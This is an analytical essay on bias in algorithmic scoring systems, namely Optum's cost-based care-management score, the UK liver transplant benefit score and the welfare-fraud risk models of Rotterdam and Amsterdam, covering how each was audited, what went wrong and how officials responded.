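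They did not do this by race, but doing so would have made little difference. In the hospital's data, Black patients with a median score cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995, a gap of 3%. Hileman and Steele mention 10% either way as one suggested standard for a reasonably accurate ratio. The vendor was also thinking about costs. In comments published by the Society of Actuaries, it complained that an earlier round of tests did not measure accuracy for whole groups of employees, which matters to insurers.

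Outside researchers seldom had a chance to find the problem. Milena Gianfrancesco, an epidemiologist, told Nature that such researchers often cannot get both a commercial algorithm and the health data needed to test it. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, the inputs, the target and the health outcomes for the same patients. The hospital also had these records, and Optum had most of them. When the researchers contacted Optum after finishing their analysis, the company repeated the comparison on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data and found the same pattern. It apparently could have done this earlier, but its accuracy tests gave it no reason to. An *outcome audit* compares the scores people were given with what later happened to them, group by group, and a hospital could do one every year.

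### What happens when the target changes

AI researchers use *label* for the quantity that a program learns to predict, and *label bias* for an error built into that quantity. Label bias also occurs outside medicine. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of arrest records, which reflect where the police patrol as well as where people commit crimes. A program trained to predict arrests will learn both patterns.

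To measure how much the label matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. They used the same method each time and left out race, changing only the label. One program predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. These are the results for the 3% of patients each program ranked highest.

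| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others, so someone could have defended choosing any of the three on overall performance. The Black share of the selected patients nearly doubled from the first program to the last, so a choice that looked like a technical detail had a large effect on who got a nurse.

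Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they tend to raise spending on primary care. Even a hospital trying only to save money would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost, and doing so would have selected more Black patients.

The researchers then worked with Optum on a new version of the score that kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced future cost as the target with an index that combined cost and health. In Optum's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the measure of bias counted chronic conditions and the new target included a prediction of health. Still, the change required no new data and no statistical correction for race.

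### The vendor's reply

Nature reported that Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". Optum argued that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant for choosing patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the study had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

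The first argument describes how hospitals were supposed to use the score, but at this hospital the doctors' choices hardly changed the racial make-up of the programme. The second is true, and would be a good defence if the company had sold the score only for setting budgets and premiums. But Hileman and Steele's report, drawing on vendors' own materials, describes Impact Pro's outputs as recommended for care and case management as well as for actuarial work and underwriting. Hospitals share the responsibility because they decided to treat predicted cost as a measure of need.

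Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that people should compare such results with human decisions before concluding that an algorithm has made things worse. In his team's unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but less so than the people. The hospital's data cannot show whether Impact Pro was also less biased than doctors, because the doctors there chose among patients the score had already sorted. Testing this would require data on patients whom doctors chose without the score.

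### Whether hospitals still use cost scores

On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. Senator Ron Wyden's office announced letters to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth, in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms* (2019). The researchers hoped that Optum would use the new target in a future version of its software. There appears to be no public record of whether or when it did.

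If the hospital was already using the score in 2013, when its data begin, about six years passed before the demonstration. There seems to be no earlier warning on record about the score itself. But health researchers had known since at least the 1990s that the American health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Anyone who also knew that the score predicted cost could have foreseen the result.

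The clearest later statement about the use of these scores is Obermeyer's 2024 testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*. Obermeyer believed the senators' letters had made a great impact, but said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He recommended that public insurance programmes reject such labels and check whether an algorithm predicts what its seller claims. He did not say how many hospitals were involved. In a 2025 review, Coots and colleagues also call predicting cost "a common strategy" for choosing patients, but they cite the 2019 study for this. Some hospitals and insurers probably still use cost scores to choose patients in 2026, though how many is unknown.

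Later researchers have mostly tested prediction targets on research data instead of auditing the scores that hospitals use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) measured how differently a program learns from Black and White patients' data. The two groups differed clearly when predicted cost determined who was at high risk, but the study detected no difference when predicted chronic conditions did. This supports the 2019 result, although the groups still differed among lower-risk patients.

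Chronic conditions are also a flawed target, because they enter the records only after a doctor diagnoses them. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared a model trained on recorded diagnoses with one trained on blood tests, using each to choose 10% of participants for testing. The first model found 32% of the non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, and the second found 89%. The share found among white participants did not change. Most of the gain came from testing 74% of non-white people without a diagnosis instead of 26%. Only about 3% of those tested had the disease with either model. Training on blood tests moved testing toward a group with more undiagnosed diabetes, but did little to identify which individuals had it.

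Obermeyer and colleagues also counted chronic conditions from recorded diagnoses. If Black patients at the hospital were more likely to have undiagnosed illnesses, the real gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score was wider than the reported gap of 4.8 conditions to 3.8.

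## The UK score that ranks patients for donor livers

Impact Pro predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. The score that ranks UK patients for donor livers directly predicts survival, the outcome its designers cared about, but only over the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, began using it on 20 March 2018. A patient group had warned three years earlier that the five-year limit would disadvantage younger people, and there is no public record that the limit has changed. A second fault caused most patients with liver cancer to be passed over until October 2022.

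### What the score decides

Before 2018, each British region shared out its own livers, giving priority to the most severely ill. Doctors measured severity with UKELD, a formula based on a few blood tests. The new scheme has a single national list. When a donor dies of a brain injury, a computer works out a Transplant Benefit Score for every compatible adult on the list, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the patient or the doctors turn it down, the offer passes to the next patient. The score uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*.

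Many livers reach patients by other routes. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that children and people with sudden liver failure have priority, and that when a donor's heart has stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose the recipient. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, about 2,400 of the roughly 6,600 liver transplants from deceased donors used a liver that the score had directed to a named patient, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

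The scheme's public web page, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists the expected benefits as more years of life gained from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy, the working group that proposed the approach in November 2014 defined benefit, without setting a time limit, as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant.

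### Five years with the liver, minus five years without

The limit came in when statisticians turned the definition into a calculation. Write T₁ for the time a patient would live with the offered liver, and T₀ for the time without any transplant. The score is then

TBS = E[min(T₁, 5 years)] − E[min(T₀, 5 years)].

E is the model's average prediction, and "min" means that anyone who lives longer than five years counts as living exactly five. The result is in days, and neither term can exceed 1,826.

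The developers chose five years because follow-up data for that period "were readily available" and longer records were not. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote this explanation and describe the result as a mismatch between the target and the intended goal. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, notes that few patients are still waiting after two years, so even the five-year survival curve for patients without a transplant was based on little data beyond that point.

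A modelling study published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in May 2024 showed how the calculation affects people of different ages. The researchers took blood results and ages from patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, filled in the other details with representative synthetic data, and calculated scores. These are the median scores.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
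|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 days | 712 days |
| Median score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between two medians.)

The older group's predicted gain is almost twice the younger group's. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the first row, predicted survival without a transplant, where the groups differ by 598 days. Their predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days. Even if a transplant guaranteed survival for all five years, a younger patient with 861 predicted days without one would score only 1,826 − 861 = 965, well below the older group's median.

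Two hypothetical patients show what the limit leaves out. A 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 12 with one, a gain of 11 years. A 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one, a gain of 32. The score counts only the first five years, so it gives the 65-year-old a benefit of 5 − 1 = 4 years and the 30-year-old 5 − 3 = 2. It leaves out seven of the older patient's years after the transplant and 30 of the younger patient's.

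About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the first term of the score is around four and a half years for almost everyone. Because that term hardly varies, the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without a liver, as Narayanan and colleagues point out. They find this ironic, because predicting survival after a transplant was supposed to be the new system's main advantage over the old one.

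The score is open to question even as a ranking by urgency. In the Edinburgh data, the older and younger groups were equally ill by three standard measures of liver disease, with a median UKELD of 56 in both, but the score predicted that the older group would die much sooner. Older people with the same blood results may be at greater risk, but the researchers warned that the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. They also found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent.

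### How cancer came to raise predicted survival

The other fault affected patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main liver cancer for which British surgeons offer transplants. These patients make up nearly a fifth of the adults who join the list for planned transplants. The model predicted that they would survive longer on the list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, so the score rarely directed livers to them during the scheme's first three years.

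Doctors normally hope to catch such an absurdity by reading the model's *coefficients*, the numbers that set how much each fact about a patient raises or lowers the predicted risk. Narayanan and colleagues recall a pneumonia model from some decades ago that rated people with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and researchers spotted the problem before anyone used the model. The liver score also has readable coefficients, but none stands for "has cancer", because the statisticians fitted two separate models of survival on the waiting list, one to 3,859 registrations without cancer and one to 660 with it.

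Each model starts from a baseline survival curve S₀(t), the chance that a typical patient is still alive at time t, and adjusts it for the individual:

S(t) = S₀(t)^r,

where r is the patient's risk relative to the typical patient, calculated from the coefficients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline two-year survival is 50% in the model without cancer and 70% in the cancer model. In the cancer model, a large tumour raises r to 1.3, and survival falls to 0.7^1.3, or about 63%. The coefficient looks sensible, because a larger tumour makes the outlook worse. But a patient with r = 1 in the first model who then develops that tumour goes from 50% to 63%. The error lies in the gap between the two baselines, which no coefficient measures.

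To see the problem, someone has to run the same patient, or a whole simulated population, through both models. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter to *The Lancet* by Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two colleagues, brought it to wider medical attention.

It is less clear why the cancer baseline was too high. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Their livers did work better and fewer of them were in hospital, but they were older, with a median age of 58 against 53. The NHS Blood and Transplant methods paper gives other likely causes. Data on cancer patients beyond two years was especially scarce. The original models also treated every new patient as if they had joined the list in the first year of the data, which was 2006 for most diseases but 2009 for cancer.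 The position of the curve varied greatly with the year chosen.

### Who noticed, and when

The patient group warned about age through official channels in 2015: "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that a younger person who dies loses more expected years of life, and that long waits damage careers and family plans. The group could see the problem without a simulation, just by reading how the proposed score would measure benefit.

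The first sign of the cancer fault was the low number of offers going to named cancer patients. The committee of liver doctors that monitors the scheme noticed this, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHS Blood and Transplant, set up a working unit to investigate. Narayanan and colleagues write that only a simulated population could reveal the fault. This is true of the error in the models, but the committee had already noticed its effect on offers.

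By July 2021 officials were telling patient charities that the score had probably overestimated how long cancer patients would survive without a transplant, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Minutes of the Twelveth Meeting of the Liver Patient Groups and OTDT* (2021). The advisory group had approved a change that May, and it took effect on 4 October 2022, five months before the *Lancet* letter appeared.

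Press coverage in 2023 focused on age. BBC News reported that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than those over 60 before the scheme began, and 156 days longer afterwards. The "four times" in its headline refers to the growth in this gap, not in the whole wait. The BBC and the *Financial Times*, which published an investigation in November, both reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had joined the list in July 2021.

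PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* reports that NHS Blood and Transplant had arranged to write to everyone on the list when the scheme began. Meredith joined three years later and found out about the score by accident, as Narayanan and colleagues recount from the *Financial Times*. Her liver doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She later came across an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and his team. It let her test the formula herself, which Equifax's borrowers could not do, and see how the score treated people of her age.

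Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. The Edinburgh study supports a weaker claim, since it found that many younger patients could reach the necessary score if they became extremely ill. It is also the earliest published measurement linking the age gap to how the score is calculated.

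| | Five-year limit | Cancer fault |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2015, a patient group | By November 2019, the monitoring committee |
| Demonstration | May 2024, the Edinburgh study | By May 2021, the working unit |
| Correction | None on record by December 2026 | 4 October 2022 |

The same scheme also had an ordinary malfunction. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change that affected how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver. Staff removed the change eight days later.

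### What the monitoring reports measured

NHS Blood and Transplant has monitored the scheme with reports roughly every six months. The reports give the numbers of new patients on the list, offers and transplants, and describe what happens to patients over the following months. They also compare 90-day and one-year survival after a transplant with the same figures from before the scheme.

These reports did contain evidence about age. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Thirty-Six Month Review*, from April 2021, found that the ages of people who received livers from brain-dead donors had changed since the scheme began, with a p-value of 0.0005. The October 2025 report gave 0.00066. A p-value measures how unlikely such a difference would be if only chance were at work. It doesn't show which ages gained or by how much, and the summaries of both reports leave that out. A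 committee member who read only the summary would learn that recipients' ages had changed, but not how, from a list that also included blood groups and transplant centres.

The age of people joining the list had barely changed, with a median of 55 before and after, so the change in who received livers needed another explanation. But the summaries gave most prominence to deaths on the list and removals because patients had become too ill, and these had fallen in every age group. They had not fallen among patients with liver cancer, which made the fault affecting those patients much easier to notice.

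The summaries give no waiting times by age and no estimate of the years of life gained, although more life-years was one of the scheme's two expected benefits. One-year survival after a transplant cannot show a difference that appears after five years. The working unit also ran 14 simulations on patients who were on the list in 2018–19. Its main measures were deaths and removals from the list for each disease, how often a cancer patient ranked first, and total expected years of life. None of these compared age groups, so the 2022 update could repair the cancer fault without exposing the other one.

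### The case for the score

The strongest argument for the scheme is that fewer people die waiting. In its first three years, 3% of new patients died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list, down from 6% in the three years before. At six months the figure fell from 8% to 5%. A larger supply of livers cannot explain this, because surgeons performed slightly fewer transplants than before. The Edinburgh researchers, who criticised the score, acknowledged that death rates on the list had become equal across ages. Older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting, so part of the shift in livers towards them corrected an existing unfairness.

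Longer follow-up makes the benefit look smaller. Under the scheme, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper from May 2020, shows that survival on the list was already improving for most diseases among patients registered up to 2016, before the scheme began in 2018. The new score also came in at the same time as national sharing, which by itself could have sent livers to very ill patients in regions that had too few. The scheme probably saved lives, but how many of them the score saved is uncertain, because nobody kept a group of patients on the old system for comparison.

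The critics' letter drew two replies in *The Lancet*, which a reader summarised in a comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed to the fall in deaths. The critics had suggested using MELD, a severity score common abroad, and Qu and Schmelzle replied that MELD has its own problems with cancer patients. Both replies make fair points about how hard it is to rank these patients. But the risk that cancer will return belongs in the prediction of survival *after* a transplant. It is no reason to predict that a tumour lengthens life without a transplant, and NHS Blood and Transplant had already changed its prediction of survival without one.

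Defenders can also argue that urgency is the right basis for ranking, whatever the score was meant to do. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the service must prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need". The British Liver Trust describes three possible goals: need, which puts the sickest first; utility, which favours whoever would live longest with the liver; and benefit, the official choice, which combines the two. Most national schemes rank by need. People find it easy to understand, and doctors can predict who will die soon far better than who will live longest after surgery. But the sickest patients may get fewer years from a liver.

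On this view, the score is defensible but misnamed. A young person who can survive another two years may reasonably wait behind an older one who has months. The 2015 objection is then much weaker, because it was based on the assumption that years of life gained should count. The Edinburgh finding is harder to answer, because the American scheme and the Eurotransplant scheme, which covers several European countries, also rank by severity but do not favour older patients. A defender of the British score has to show that age predicts death on the waiting list as strongly as it does in the model.

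Survival is also a narrow measure of need. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a later transplant less likely to succeed, and that some die. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations accept that the scheme has reduced deaths but describe people who lost jobs and years of normal life while on the list, some of whom reported suicidal thoughts. But Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that with too few livers, helping one group disadvantages another.

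### Why change was slow

The cancer correction took almost three years from the first formal concern, even though hardly anyone seems to have opposed it. Doctors on the working unit found the first re-estimated models' scores reasonable for cancer patients but not for other patients. The statisticians suspected that the fall in deaths on the list had affected the new estimates. They replaced the unreliable baseline curves with simulated ones, drawn from other registries, that clinicians judged realistic. Covid interrupted the work, and the approved change then waited 17 months, at least partly for IT staff to build it.

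The advisory group must monitor equal access to transplants but is required to meet only twice a year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups*. Those terms give votes to the transplant centres and a children's representative, but not to patients. The age problem was also harder to fix than the cancer prediction, which could be corrected by admitting a technical error, because extending the five-year limit would mean denying livers to some older patients who would die without them.

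A formal review of the whole scheme asked for patients' views in spring 2025, when the British Liver Trust circulated a survey. The seven organisations urged the review to give more weight to years gained after the first five, now that longer records exist. The draft recommendations, which PSC Support's *NLOS* discussed in September, instead proposed ranking by need, with quality of life and other clinical facts added to UKELD. (PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.) The review also recommended that age not enter the new score as an unadjusted variable, and proposed an appeals process and a calculator open to patients.

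If NHS Blood and Transplant adopts this plan, it will settle the conflict between the score and its stated goal partly by changing the goal. A younger patient's extra decades would still not count, but being young would no longer lower the score in the same way. PSC Support welcomed most of the plan but objected to the delays, citing the draft's finding that some agreed adjustments had not been made after more than five years. Until a new system is shown to be fair, PSC Support wants local doctors to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors have used that freedom to help patients with low scores.

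In his December 2025 message in *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and the statistician Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had served on the working unit that corrected the cancer fault and had co-authored both the *Lancet* letter and the Edinburgh study. There appears to be no public record of a replacement score going into use by December 2026.

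## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 until 2021, when it suspended the system, Rotterdam used a model to pick some welfare recipients for fraud investigations. People who received a letter about an investigation could not tell whether the model had picked them. Amsterdam built a model for much the same purpose, tried it on real applications for a few months in 2023, and dropped it.

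### How Rotterdam chose whom to investigate

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and every year the city investigates some of them to check that they are entitled to it. Until 2021 it chose some at random, some through studies of a particular question or group, and some with a risk model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, examines the 2020–21 version of this model in detail for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

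The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, languages, relationships and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is female. Each tree corrected some of the errors of the trees before it, and the combined result was a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. A small mistake could cost someone part or all of their benefit, or lead to a large demand for repayment.

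The city told the reporters that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that nobody received too much or too little for too long. But the model was trained to predict whether an investigator had recorded fraud or another breach of the rules. Someone who was receiving too little would presumably have counted as "no fraud", so training did not reward the model for finding them.

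The city's evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random selection turned up some breach in about 21% of cases. If the 50% improvement applies to that rate, 100 investigations would uncover about 32 cases instead of 21, and the other 68 people would go through an investigation that found no breach. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing".

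### Fraud is on record only where someone looked

The model learned from 12,707 past investigations, according to a WIRED story reprinted by PS News (2023). Investigators had recorded a breach in about half of them, far above the 21% in the random sample, presumably because tips and themed studies had pointed them to people more likely to be in breach. Outcomes are recorded only for people someone chose to check, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*.

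In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 recipients, and every year 200 people in each group have an error in their benefits. In the first year, the city investigates 100 people in A because of tips, which are right half the time, and 100 people in B at random. It then trains a model whose only input is a person's group, investigates 200 people from the group with the higher score, and adds the results to the data.

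| Year | Investigated in A | Errors found in A | Investigated in B | Errors found in B | Error rate on record, A | Error rate on record, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 26% | 20% |

After the first year, A looks far riskier than B, although errors are equally common in both. The model therefore sends every investigator to A, where they find errors at the ordinary rate of 20%. A's recorded rate falls but stays above B's, because the results of the tips stay in the data. The annual figures show 40 errors a year in A and none in B, so anyone reading them would think the model was working. Meanwhile, overpaid people in B run up debts that nobody tells them about.

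The model went wrong because the city had used tips to pick the people it checked in one group and had picked them at random in the other. Checking more people from A than from B would not cause this by itself. If the city had picked all its first-year cases at random, with 300 from A and 100 from B, it would have found errors in about 20% of each.

Rotterdam did not release the outcomes of its investigations, so nobody outside the city can say which real groups its data misrepresented in this way. Its random samples would also have weakened the loop by adding some new information. But the training data clearly included too few young people. It had 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Age influenced the score nearly three times as much as any other factor, and younger people scored higher.

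### The audit office's warning and the reporters' reconstruction

The earliest warning on record came from the city's audit office in April 2021. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology", 2021) warned that an input such as low literacy could stand in for another trait and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. PS News reported that the auditors also found residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Four days after publication, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be done lawfully.

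The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations and suspended the model in the middle of that year. It told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had also found bias, and that it had changed the inputs four times, failed to remove the bias and given up. The model's programmers had already written a script to check whether people of a given age, sex, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The city confirmed that nobody had used it, so the assessments must have been done without it.

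The reporters needed nearly two years to get the material for an outside test. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the finished model. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. The charts came as a web page whose source code contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened. Feathers (2023) noted in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

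With the records and the model, the reporters ran two tests. Write d = 1 if a person's score is in the top tenth, G for membership of a group, and C for everything else in the person's file. The first test, *statistical parity*, asks whether the model flags two groups equally often:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0).

The second, *controlled statistical parity*, asks the same about people who are otherwise identical:

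P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c).

For the second test, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. They did the same for the other inputs. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made a high score 2.2 times as likely, and language is a close stand-in for ethnic background among Dutch welfare recipients.

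The results for parents show why both tests are needed. Parents' share of the top tenth of scores was about 1.7 times their share of the data, but when the reporters gave everyone one child, the share of people flagged was only 1.09 times as high as before. Most of the excess came from traits that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. The effects of different traits also added up, so a dataset in which everyone was a migrant mother produced more than five times as many flags as one in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

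These results establish which traits raised the score, but not whether the model was wrong about the people who had them. The reporters lacked data on outcomes, so they could not check whether women broke the rules less often than men with the same score. The city had the records to do this outcome audit, at least for people it had already investigated.

Rotterdam had stopped using the model well over a year before the reporters published in March 2023, though the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits them with forcing the city to suspend it.

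### Smart Check before its launch

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, news broke that the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the child care benefits system, with the help of an algorithm. Amsterdam's officials wanted to show that they could do better. They designed Smart Check to screen new welfare applications, whereas Rotterdam's model ranked people already on welfare.

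Caseworkers did this screening by hand, and more than half of the investigations they prompted found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to the Pulitzer Center, it projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 facts about an application, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. It predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

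Before the launch, the city had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports used figures supplied by the city to calculate four common measures of bias for the first version of the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants with nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
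| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing wrong whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, but harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures. When applications from one group contain errors more often than those from another, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on others. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted needless investigations to fall equally on every group. This measure is also easier to calculate, because it requires checking only the people the model flagged, whereas the false positive rate requires knowing how many of the others had nothing wrong.

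For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In the May 2022 results, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes and found that caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

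The team then *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose investigators had found 60 of 100 non-Western applications and 50 of 100 Western ones worth investigating. Giving less weight to the 60 and more to the 50, with opposite changes for the remaining cases, can make the weighted figure 55 in both groups. On the earlier applications, reweighting removed almost all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city stated in its national Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model now treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive traits.

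In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city to abandon the project. It considered the intrusion disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to the use of age as a risk factor. The city dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, and that this bias would be hard to detect.

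### What the pilot showed

During the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that the flagged applications were about as likely as before to contain a problem. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

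Amsterdam's model flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Training on such data made its scores too high for a fixed cut-off of 0.56. Rotterdam avoided this problem because it investigated a set number of people from the top of a ranking. Raising Amsterdam's cut-off would have reduced the flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

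Part of the gap may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. The rate for women would then be 18.3%, so the model would have wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. If it were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that wide would still occur about one time in twelve.

The city's own account fits this reading. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated. The city's account also says that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports' version is better supported on that point because it published the underlying counts, which came from the city. But the two journalistic reports disagree about the comparison with the old method.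 Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so there was nothing to compare it with during the pilot.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for welfare in Amsterdam, ended the project in late November 2023. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. The council backed the decision the following April.

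### Why Amsterdam found out sooner

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Used on real cases | 2017 to mid-2021 | Spring and summer 2023 |
| First warning | April 2021, audit office | March 2022, Participation Council |
| Demonstration | 2021, the city's own assessments | May 2022 for the first version; 2023 for the reweighted one |
| Correction | Mid-2021, suspended | November 2023, stopped |

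The first warning about Amsterdam's model came about a year before it scored a real applicant, while the first warning about Rotterdam's came about four years after it had started scoring people. Rotterdam may have had doubts earlier, since it kept changing the model's inputs, but there is no dated public record of them.

Amsterdam's team had chosen a measure of bias in advance, arranged for people to check the flagged cases, and knew that the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias. Rotterdam's code contained a usable test, but no rule required anyone to run it. Without the live pilot, Amsterdam would have had no reason to doubt its reweighted model, which had looked fair on older applications.

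Money does not explain the difference. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the whole project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The total was less than a quarter of one year's projected savings. The comparison makes Amsterdam look slightly better than it should, because its officials had seen the national scandal and Rotterdam's audit, and had worked on Smart Check for about four years before the pilot, which gave them an answer in months.

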